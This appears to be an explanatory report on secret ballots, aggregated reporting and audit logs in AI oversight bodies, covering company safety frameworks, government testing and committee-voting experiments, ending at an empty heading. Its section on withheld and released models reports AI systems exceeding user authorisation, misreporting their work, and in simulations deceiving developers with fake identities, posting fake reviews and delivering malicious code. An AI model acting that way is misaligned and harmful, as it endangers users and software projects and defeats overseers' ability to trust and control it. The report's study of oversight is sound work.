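# Anonymous voting, aggregated reporting and public audit logs in bodies that make AI safety decisions

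## Oversight bodies, accountability and the three tools

An AI oversight body is a group with authority to decide, advise or report on whether an AI system, or the company that develops it, is acceptably safe. Some of these bodies sit inside companies, some belong to governments, and a few are panels of outside scientists. Most deliberate in private. Their members handle trade secrets and security-sensitive test results, and may speak more freely in private. But this privacy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision followed the evidence, or whether anyone objected to it.

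Anonymous voting, aggregated reporting and public audit logs each give outsiders a partial view of this work. Older institutions have used versions of these tools, and researchers have measured the effects in some of those institutions.

### Kinds of oversight body

A committee of a company's board of directors usually has the most direct power over a release, because directors govern the company and can replace its executives. OpenAI has a four-person committee that can halt a release it finds unsafe, as Fortune (2025) reported. Below the board, a developer may keep an internal safety group of employees who study test results and recommend a course of action to management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has this role, according to OpenAI (2025).

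An oversight body can keep its name even as its powers change. When OpenAI's board committee began in May 2024, its task was to make recommendations to the full board, and its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024).

A government testing office runs its own experiments on AI models, often before release and with the developer's consent. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that, as of July 2026, nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers had a legal duty to heed CAISI, and that the British office also lacked direct regulatory powers. Other officials may hold the power that the testers lack. The US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls in 2026 to block two models made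 by Anthropic.

A state agency may also receive reports from developers about safety incidents, as one in California does, but receiving them gives it no say over whether a model is released. A scientific panel, such as the one the United Nations has set up for AI, is even further from that decision. It reviews research and reports on the state of the evidence, but does not rule on particular products.

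Schuett, Reuel and Carlier concluded in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that it is very difficult, if not impossible, for a developer to make the decisions of an internal ethics committee legally binding. An outside board can bind the company by contract, but if the company defies the board, the worst legal result is liability for the breach. Advisers can also apply pressure without a contract, by publishing their advice or resigning. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes equipment for police forces, resigned publicly after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. The rules on what a purely advisory body may publish therefore largely determine how much influence it has.

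### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a minister, or an institution, such as a court. This definition is narrower and easier to test than the everyday use of "accountable", which often means little more than open or well behaved.

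An oversight body's accountability depends on who must answer to whom, for what, and with what consequences. Suppose a testing office clears a model that later turns out to help with cyberattacks. The head of the office might have to explain to a legislative committee why the tests seemed sufficient, and the legislators might cut the office's budget or press for a new head.

Bovens considered the possibility of a sanction essential to accountability, even if nobody ever imposes one, because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The consequence can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and it need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot enforce a recommendation but can prompt a parliament to act on it. Transparency alone does not meet this standard, because a document can be published without anyone having the standing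 to ask questions about it. All three tools have the same limit, since they produce information that somebody must still be in a position to use.

AI oversight involves several of these relationships at once. The developer answers to the oversight body for the safety of its model. The oversight body answers for the quality of its rulings to others, such as the company's full board, a legislature or the public. Individual members answer for their own votes and conduct to colleagues, to whoever appoints them, and perhaps to a profession. A reform can strengthen one relationship without strengthening another. For example, if an agency publishes a summary of safety incidents with the companies' names removed, the public learns something about the agency's work but cannot hold any particular developer to account.

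The gap between a body and its members is a case of what Bovens called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for it. A forum can respond by treating the organisation as a single actor, by making its head answer for everyone, by holding every member answerable for the whole, or by judging each person on their own contribution. Bovens thought the last approach was by far the most morally adequate, and he accepted collective responsibility only in special circumstances, for example in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets.

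A safety panel of five is a small collegiate body, so there is a reasonable case for making all members jointly responsible for its rulings and not publishing individual votes. But if a ruling passes three to two and goes wrong, the two members who voted against it share the blame and may have no way to prove that they dissented.

### The three tools

Anonymous voting reveals the total but hides how each member voted. Aggregated reporting publishes counts or summaries of cases without names or individual records. A public audit log is a published, dated record of decisions. The body can add entries, but nobody can change existing ones unnoticed, usually because each new entry includes a mathematical fingerprint of the earlier ones.

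A body could disclose the outcome of a decision, the reasons for it, the votes, the members' names, and their interests (shares, consulting work or other ties that might sway them). The three tools handle these differently.

| | Anonymous voting | Aggregated reporting | Public audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | For each ruling | As a count over many rulings | For each ruling, with its date |
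| Reasons | No | In summary at most | If the body enters them |
| Votes | The total only | Perhaps a count of split rulings | If the body enters them |
| Names | Never beside a vote | No | If the body enters them |
| Interests | No | As a count of members with ties | If the body enters them |

A body must separately choose whether information goes to other panel members, the company's management, a regulator or the public. The word "anonymous" is unclear unless the rules specify who cannot see how each member voted. A secret ballot may hide votes even from the other members. Members may also vote openly in the room and withhold names only from outsiders, which protects a dissenter from public anger but not from the chair's displeasure.

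Financial auditing uses graded access of this sort. External auditors see a company's internal records without making the proprietary details public. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) recommend the same arrangement for AI in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*. They also point to the US drug regulator, which publishes the results of its pharmaceutical inspections. One level of disclosure rarely suits everyone because courts, auditors, professional peers and interest groups want different information and judge by different criteria. Bovens called this the problem of many eyes.

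An imagined case makes the tools easier to compare. A panel of five must decide whether a developer may release a new model. Three members vote to allow the release if the developer first adds a filter against requests for help with cyberattacks. Two vote against it because they think the developer tested the model too briefly. One member of the majority does paid consulting for a large customer of the developer.

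Under anonymous voting, the panel would publish the outcome and the total, 3 to 2. Outsiders would learn that the panel was divided, but not over what, and they would not learn about the consulting work. The secrecy of each vote depends partly on how many combinations of members could have produced the total. To an outsider, any of ten pairs could have cast the two votes against. A member who voted for release can rule herself out, which leaves six pairs, and a dissenter only needs to identify one other dissenter among four colleagues. A single remark in the discussion may be enough to identify who dissented. A 5 to 0 total would reveal every member's vote. Re-identification means working out who is behind an anonymous vote or record by combining it with other facts, and small groups are especially vulnerable to it.

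With aggregated reporting, the panel would report only at the end of the year. It might announce that, of twelve models, it had allowed eight, attached conditions to three and refused one, that four of the rulings were split, and that one member had declared a financial tie. Readers could see from this whether the panel ever refuses a model, but they could not examine the ruling on this model or find out whether the member with the tie took part in it. Re-identification is also a danger, because if only one developer postponed a launch that year, readers will guess that the panel refused its model.

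With a public audit log, the panel would post an entry on the day of the ruling, giving the model version, the test reports received, the condition and the reasons. It would post a second entry once the developer had added the filter. If the model caused harm six months later, the panel could not rewrite its reasons or weaken the condition in the original entry; it would have to add a dated correction. This protects only what the panel chose to enter, so if it left out the two dissents, the log would preserve an incomplete account.

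A body can combine the three tools. Its public log entry for a decision could include the anonymous vote total, and the body could compile its annual figures by counting log entries, so that anyone could check them.

### Privacy, candour and trust

Disclosure can reduce privacy by exposing facts about members, developers or the people who reported a problem. It can also reduce candour, meaning reviewers' willingness to speak and vote according to the evidence as they see it. It can damage trust among reviewers, meaning their confidence that colleagues will keep private discussions private and judge a case on its merits. Concealment does not reliably protect any of these. Members who cannot see who dissented may start to suspect one another, and anonymity that fails may do more harm than openness from the start, because people will have relied on it when they spoke.

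Being watched also changes how people work, in two opposing ways. The discipline effect is the extra care people take because others will see their work. A panel member who knows her name will appear beside her vote may read the appendix to a test report that she would otherwise have skipped. The conformity effect is the tendency to say what others expect because they will hear it. The same member may learn from the appendix that the tests were weak and still vote with the chair.

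Both effects arise from career concerns, meaning a member's interest in appearing competent to future employers, voters or peers. A lone dissenter looks foolish if the majority turns out to be right, so a member who is unsure may prefer to risk being wrong along with everyone else.

The direction of the pressure to conform depends on who is watching. Managers who want to ship a product expect a yes, while a public that has just read about a disaster may expect a no, even where the evidence favours release. Schuett and colleagues observed that members of an internal board have less protection from repercussions if they argue for unwelcome measures, and argued that a company should not be able to remove members for the substance of their decisions. This kind of job security is a partial alternative to secrecy because it lets members vote under their own names at lower risk.

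### An early list of design choices

There was little research on AI ethics boards when Schuett and colleagues wrote about them in April 2023. They discussed the choices to be made about a board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They expected nearly all boards to decide by voting. They listed what the voting rules would have to settle, including the majority required, who may vote, whether all votes count equally, the quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part), and whether members may abstain or vote by proxy.

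Schuett and colleagues warned that a board whose required majority or quorum is too high might be unable to adopt decisions and so drift towards inaction. Inaction is cautious if releases need the board's approval, because a deadlocked board then blocks them, but not if releases go ahead unless the board objects.

They named paper ballots, a show of hands, postal voting and electronic voting as possible methods. A show of hands reveals every vote to the room, while a paper ballot can keep votes secret. They treated the choice as procedural and did not discuss whether votes should be secret.

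They asked which decisions a board should document and communicate, what exactly it should record, and who should get access, but they recommended no single answer. They found that practice varied. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post on Facebook and Instagram, circulated minutes to its members within a week but did not publish them, though it had sometimes allowed reporters into its meetings. Google's external advisory council had planned to publish a report summarising its discussions, but the company shut the council down a week after announcing it. Axon's board published two annual reports.

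They wrote that a board with substantial powers needs adequate oversight itself, and that a central organisation overseeing the boards of various companies might provide it. They also left this matter to later research.

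## Safety decisions at AI companies and in US government testing

Outsiders can use AI companies' published rules to learn fairly well who has the power to release a model, but they can seldom learn how anyone used that power in a particular case. They can learn neither of these things about US government testing, because officials have kept the testing rules confidential and do not have to publish the results.

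### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. The framework is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

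OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence first. It can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose others. The chief executive can reject its recommendation or decide without its participation, and OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

The group has little independence from the person it advises. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its chair and members to renewable one-year terms, so a member who opposes a launch may be opposing the person who decides whether to reappoint them. The group does not need to vote, since the chair makes any final decisions on its behalf. Anonymous voting would therefore change nothing unless OpenAI first made the group's recommendations depend on a vote.

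The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as chair. Altman was no longer among the named members. The company said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse decisions. But Fortune described the committee as able to halt a release itself. The difference would matter if the committee wanted to stop a launch and the other directors did not.

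OpenAI records more about its safety decisions than it publishes. It has committed to documenting the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, excluding highly sensitive material. For major releases, OpenAI publishes information about the tests, the results in each area of risk and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise any of this. These commitments do not cover votes, dissents or whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

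A second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, followed in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Under it, the company documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This document would be very useful to outsiders, who could check later whether any of those conditions had occurred. But OpenAI has committed only to documenting the justification and to publishing "details" of its assessments when a model launches.

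OpenAI does promise to publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update to this second framework. That is the closest the company comes to a public audit log. However, the changelog covers changes to the rules, not the decisions made under them, and readers would have to find any unannounced edits themselves.

Individual directors can still speak for themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee's deliberations cannot meet that standard because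 they are unpublished. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. If the committee held a secret ballot and published a split vote without names, many readers would assume that Christiano had voted against release, because he had already declared his concern.

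Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board of directors and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company and elect some of the directors. Under the October 2024 version of its safety policy, the chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to release a model, and had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. A launch did not need the trust's approval, so the trust's power lay mainly in choosing directors.

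### Twelve safety frameworks compared

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are among twelve that AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Under the California law that requires incident reports, a large developer now risks a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own policy, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed what the twelve documents commit each company to do. It scored every company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company or a critic could dispute any individual score.

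Total scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, which covered board-level oversight, decision-making, internal challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. The median score was 20%, but a company that matched its best peer on each item would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggested that the gap might exist because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas some of the methods needed to analyse AI risks do not exist yet. If so, companies cannot easily justify weak oversight by pointing to a lack of technical knowledge.

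| Category | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on each item |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Judging by the detailed scores, few companies had described anyone with the job of resisting commercial pressure. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on this item, and only three other companies, G42, Cohere and Microsoft, scored above zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

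Vague wording was another weakness. Most of the companies had used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for actions as serious as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's 2025 framework, however, gives the final decision to the chief executive. Several companies also measured risk against what their competitors were doing, which could let standards fall across the industry. OpenAI, for example, may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

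These scores measure written promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest, that they checked whether commitments were present but not how good they were, and that scoring involved judgement. The criteria came largely from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, so the percentages depend on that group's view of good risk management. The absence of a named risk executive or an internal audit is easier to verify than the overall ranking.

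Some of the commitments have since changed. In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, dropped a pledge to stop training any model that passed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. Its new policy allows more flexible responses. According to Semafor, one executive explained the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The old pledge gave outsiders a fixed rule to compare with the company's behaviour. A flexible policy is harder to break, so outsiders need to see the reasons for each decision to judge it.

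OpenAI's arrangements are also unsettled. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the company was preparing another version of its *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a Financial Times report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and the company's reply that the team remained. The published frameworks do not show which account is correct.

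### The withheld model

On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what a user had authorised and for telling the user what work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off: a model that keeps strictly within its limits may give up when a task becomes difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

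In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

The public therefore had the outcome, a short reason and the name of a senior employee willing to defend the decision. It did not learn:

- who made the decision, and on what date
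- whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, or the chief executive overruled the group
- whether the Safety and Security Committee held a vote, and how it divided
- whether anyone argued for releasing the model
- how far the model fell short, and where exactly the bar was

OpenAI's rules did not oblige it to disclose any of this. Its 2025 framework promises an explanation for "major deployments", and a withheld model is not a deployment. Jain's reasons also concerned whether the model followed instructions and reported honestly, which are not among the three areas the framework tracks. The decision may therefore not have had to go through the framework's procedure. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), left this unclear, stating that the company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee.

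Outsiders had far more material for judging OpenAI's decision to release its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, than for judging its decision to withhold the newer one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a public post of 1 September, gave the grounds for deciding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, runs to more than 70 pages and covers results on deception, obeying restrictions and evading monitors, as well as tests by outside evaluators. The difference makes some sense, because a withheld model poses less danger to the public, but the newer model still existed inside OpenAI, which planned to build later versions on the same base.

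The lack of a record can also hurt a company that has acted responsibly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but expected others to dismiss it as a stunt to attract investors and publicity. A dated recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group would have been a good reply. Jackson mainly objected that a private company should not make such decisions alone, because it has strong financial reasons to release the best model on the market and its rivals may be less careful. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, argued instead that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Even then, customers and investors would need some way to tell which companies manage the risks well.

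OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The company had held back its predecessor seven weeks earlier. To know whether the new model met the standard that the old one had failed, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the pass mark that OpenAI applied. A log entry from September could have recorded the old model's scores and the pass mark before the new model's release. An anonymous vote total would have shown whether the directors were divided, and a yearly count could have shown whether the episode was unusual by reporting how often the advisory group objects to a release and how often the chief executive overrules it.

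### Dissent at OpenAI

Records of dissent are of little use if people are afraid to dissent. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows any employee to raise concerns about possible violations of its rules or about how the company applies them. OpenAI has committed to tracking these reports, investigating them as appropriate, and taking corrective action when they are well founded. The framework's list of public disclosures does not include the number of reports or their outcomes.

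A yearly count of reported concerns would give outsiders some information, but it might be hard to interpret. If the count fell to zero, they could not tell whether employees had no concerns or had become afraid to report them.

Contact with people outside the company is a harder case. If a safety researcher discusses a worrying test result with an outside evaluator, the researcher may see this as part of the job, while the employer may see it as a breach of confidentiality. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, particularly when leaked test results could help an attacker. But employees who are unsure what the rules allow may avoid even permitted conversations. A secret ballot would not protect the researcher, because it hides only how people vote.

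### Government testing in the United States and Britain

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government reviews of new AI models. It asked companies to let federal officials have their most advanced models as much as 30 days ahead of a launch. The White House had finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies had to release test results or say whether a company had taken part.

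The little that the public learned came from OpenAI, which chose to disclose it. Altman said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". A company that had a less comfortable experience might well have said nothing.

The White House gave no reason for the secrecy and did not respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News. Two possible reasons are that details of a test for weapons knowledge might help someone build a weapon, and that a developer who knows the questions can train a model to pass. Both are reasons to withhold particular test questions and some of the results, but they are weaker reasons to hide which risks the government examines, what happens if a model does badly, or whether a review took place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the framework, and Tim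 Harper, who works there, argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, has also become less open. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why it no longer published its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The center had no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A shortage of staff and money might partly explain why it stopped publishing, but the government gave no explanation.

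Officials at the center had also recently begun reporting informally to an office of the White House. Critics worried that political appointees might alter or tone down its findings to benefit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The public knows of the arrangement only because two former officials described it to the Associated Press, anonymously so that current staff would not face repercussions. Without published reports, nobody outside can compare the center's findings before and after the change. A dated public log of test results would make it much easier to see whether the findings had become milder, or whether results had stopped appearing for certain companies.

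Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, saw a wider attempt to treat AI model safety as a national security matter, and therefore as subject to executive discretion and secrecy. Other federal safety agencies work more openly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

Britain's AI Security Institute has published findings on a leading model by name. On the day GPT-6.1 Astra was announced, the institute released a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to post comments against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects, as Jackson recounted.

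The institute also published the main objection to its own result, that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk, who leads the team that tests models for such behaviour, replied publicly under his own name. He still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it had described as real.

The British institute published its report even though it has no direct regulatory powers over releases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes sections on the institute's evaluations, so testing for a developer does not rule out publishing about that developer's models. However, the institute's report concerned a model that people could already use, so it did not reveal an unreleased product. This makes it a good precedent for publishing after a release, but a weaker one for publishing while a company is still deciding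 whether to release a model.

### Who can say no?

In October 2026, a group of academics proposed a test for whether an organisation's account of its own controls is worth believing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, wanted everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? And what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? In their view, a credible answer to each must contain four things:

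- a named person who owns the decision, and not merely a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will take effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest admission that neither has happened

OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra passes part of this test because the company stopped a release, which is better evidence than a written power to stop one. Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI did not say who made it, and the company's framework identifies the decision-maker only by office and allows a delegate. OpenAI also gave no count of challenges. For the US government's reviews, the public knows little beyond a rough date for the framework.

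Rosenbacke and colleagues also described the record that should support such answers. Before anyone acts on a consequential decision, the organisation would write down who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. It would later add the outcome. A supervisor with the authority to stop the system would see the full record. The public would see a summary stating that the record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and how it turned out. The organisation could classify a record's contents but not its existence, so the US government would have to disclose whether it had reviewed a model.

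Under the plan, only the supervisor would learn who had raised a challenge, so that a junior employee could object without suffering for it. Anyone who overrode a warning would be named in the record. The plan draws on all three tools by keeping dissenters anonymous, counting challenges and stops, and requiring a dated record. It also shifts some of the career risk from the person who objects to the person who goes ahead anyway.

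Naming a single owner is hard to reconcile with the case for collective responsibility in small panels. Rosenbacke and colleagues replied that the purpose is to prevent a committee structure from leaving nobody responsible for a decision, not to make one person the scapegoat for an institution's failure. A serious accident would trigger a public review, but the reviewers would judge whether the owner had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would pass such a review. If reviewers looked only at outcomes, decision-makers would have the same incentive as a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

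The same group saw two ways a weak version would fail. If the record could never lead to a correction or a sanction, naming the owner would have no practical effect. This is close to Bovens's distinction between accountability and merely providing information. If staff entered a challenge only after the decision, the record would suggest that somebody had listened to the dissenter, who in fact had no chance to change the decision. A log with reliable dates would help with the second problem but not the first.

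They argued that a company could start next week without waiting for its rivals or a new law, because it would be disclosing how it makes decisions, not what its models can do. To support starting small, they collected fifty older mechanisms, including the cord that any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull to stop production, and found that almost all had begun as a single rule that one party adopted alone. A collection like this probably overrepresents rules that survived, so it is better evidence that a small start can work than that small starts usually work.

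A public summary can also reveal who a challenger is without naming them. If it mentions a warning about biological weapons and only one member of the panel is a biologist, most readers will guess who gave the warning.

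## Laboratory experiments on secret and public committee votes

Committee members may vote differently when their votes are published. Economists have studied this with mathematical models and with experiments in which paid students vote in small committees. They have found that whether secret or public voting works better depends largely on which kind of mistake does more harm and on what the members stand to gain.

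### Actions and consequences

The models are based on career concerns. In early work by the economist Bengt Holmström, these concerns made people work harder when others could see more of what they did. Later models are about whether experts will use information they already have, rather than how hard they work.

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguished between seeing what an expert did and seeing how it turned out. In Prat's model, seeing the result is useful because the expert can then look good only by being right. Seeing the action can do harm when able experts reach one conclusion more often than weak experts do. Outsiders then give some credit for that conclusion alone, so an expert whose evidence points the other way has a reason to ignore that evidence.

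Prat's numerical example can be applied to AI testing. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous and half of all reviewers are good. A good reviewer always recognises a dangerous model but guesses when a model is safe. A poor reviewer always guesses, and no reviewer knows which kind they are. A reviewer whose tests suggest danger has a 3 in 5 chance of being good, while one whose tests suggest safety has a 1 in 3 chance.

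If outsiders see only whether the reviewer was right, the reviewer does best by reporting what the tests suggest, and is right five times in eight. If outsiders also see the recommendation and expect it to be honest, a reviewer who calls a model safe gains nothing if it is safe and looks incompetent if it is dangerous. A reviewer who calls it dangerous loses nothing if it is safe and gains credit if it is dangerous. Every reviewer therefore gives the same recommendation whatever the tests show. That recommendation is right only half the time, and outsiders learn nothing about which reviewers are competent.

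The harm arises because good reviewers in this example are better than others only at spotting danger. If they also raised false alarms on no more than a quarter of safe models, reviewers would still report honestly under publication, and outsiders could better tell which reviewers were good. Prat also saw that a promise of secrecy is hard to keep because outsiders gain most from promising not to look in the same cases where they would learn most by looking afterwards.

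Fox and Van Weelden showed in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible will choose the most likely answer, even if missing a less likely danger would do far more harm.

In *Decision making in committees*, Levy (2007) found that secret voting makes members who care about their reputations lean towards whatever the committee's rules already favour. This happens because outsiders see only the committee's decision and judge every member by it. If a reform needs more than a simple majority, these members vote against it more often, making it even harder to pass. Publishing individual votes removes this effect and makes the committee more likely to accept reforms. But Levy also found that secrecy combined with the right voting rule may produce better decisions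 than openness, so a panel should choose its voting rule and its level of secrecy together.

### What copying costs

A group can outperform its members because they make different mistakes. Suppose three members each judge correctly 70% of the time and vote independently. All three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right in another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If two members copy the first, the panel is right only as often as that member, which adds 84 mistakes per thousand decisions on average.

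A single copier lowers the panel's accuracy just as much, because the copier and the member being copied always form a majority on a panel of three. Copying also makes the outcome look more reliable than it is. When three independent members agree, they are right about 93% of the time. When two members have copied the first, every vote is 3 to 0, but the panel is right only 70% of the time. An outsider who sees only the vote total cannot tell whether the members reached their votes independently.

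However, it is sensible to follow a colleague who has much better evidence. For that to work, members need to know whose evidence is strong, and some of them have to admit that their own is weak.

### The Zurich experiment

Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested whether people will make that admission in front of an audience. Their two-member committees had to choose between red and blue, which were equally likely to be correct. Blue was the status quo, and red needed both votes.

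Each member had a one in four chance of knowing the answer. The others received a clue that was right 55% of the time. Members knew how reliable their own information was but not their partner's. An observer then estimated how likely each member was to have known the answer. Members were paid only according to this estimate, so they earned nothing directly for a correct decision.

Fehrler and Hughes compared three levels of transparency. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the committee's decision. Under "mild transparency", the observer also saw each member's vote, and under full transparency, the discussion as well. In every case the observer learned the correct colour before giving a rating.

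Under secrecy, the observer has to rate both members alike, so the members share an interest in getting the answer right. Fehrler and Hughes predicted that they would be honest with each other and choose the more likely colour. They would then make mistakes only when both were poorly informed, giving an error rate of 25.3% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.45).

Under full transparency, members don't want to reveal that their information is weak. Changing their minds would reveal it, because a well-informed member would never need to. A poorly informed member therefore has a reason to stick to an opening opinion even after hearing that it is probably wrong. Fehrler and Hughes predicted that pairs under full transparency would seldom agree on red, and would err 11.4% of the time when blue was correct but 56.1% of the time when red was correct. They predicted the same results for mild transparency as for secrecy,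 because members could still talk honestly in private.

The experiment took place at ETH Zurich in May 2013 with 132 students. Each session had 20 rounds, and the computer formed new groups of two voters and one observer for each round. A blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and a red jar held the reverse. A well-informed voter received a ball of the jar's colour, while a poorly informed voter received one that the computer drew at random. The voters declared a colour to each other, chatted by computer for 90 seconds and then voted. Observers earned more for accurate ratings. Students earned an average of 47 Swiss francs for about two hours, plus 10 for turning up.

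| What the observer saw | Errors when blue (no change) was correct | Errors when red (change) was correct | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Compared with secrecy, full transparency nearly halved the rate of mistaken changes but nearly doubled the rate of mistaken refusals to change. Both differences were statistically significant. The rise in total errors is less certain, because the totals for secrecy and full transparency each have a standard error of more than three percentage points.

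Fehrler and Hughes traced much of the difference to the discussions. Under secrecy, more than 90% of voters told their partner how good their information was, and almost none of them lied. Under full transparency, only half told their partner anything about the quality of their information. Four-fifths of those who did claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false.

The loss was clearest in pairs where one voter knew that the answer was red and the other had a misleading blue clue. These pairs never chose wrongly under secrecy, but they did so 44.8% of the time under full transparency. The theory had predicted that they would always choose wrongly under full transparency, so the students were more honest and more willing to change their minds than purely self-interested voters would have been.

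Publishing only the votes had almost the same effect on errors as publishing everything, contrary to the prediction. When only the votes were published, well-informed voters did much of the misleading. In the opening declaration, 19.2% of them lied about their colour and another 4.8% kept silent. Because the observer could rate each voter separately, a well-informed voter lost nothing when a partner chose wrongly and could look better by comparison. A panel that publishes its votes therefore cannot assume that private meetings will keep discussion honest.

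### When a wrong approval costs more

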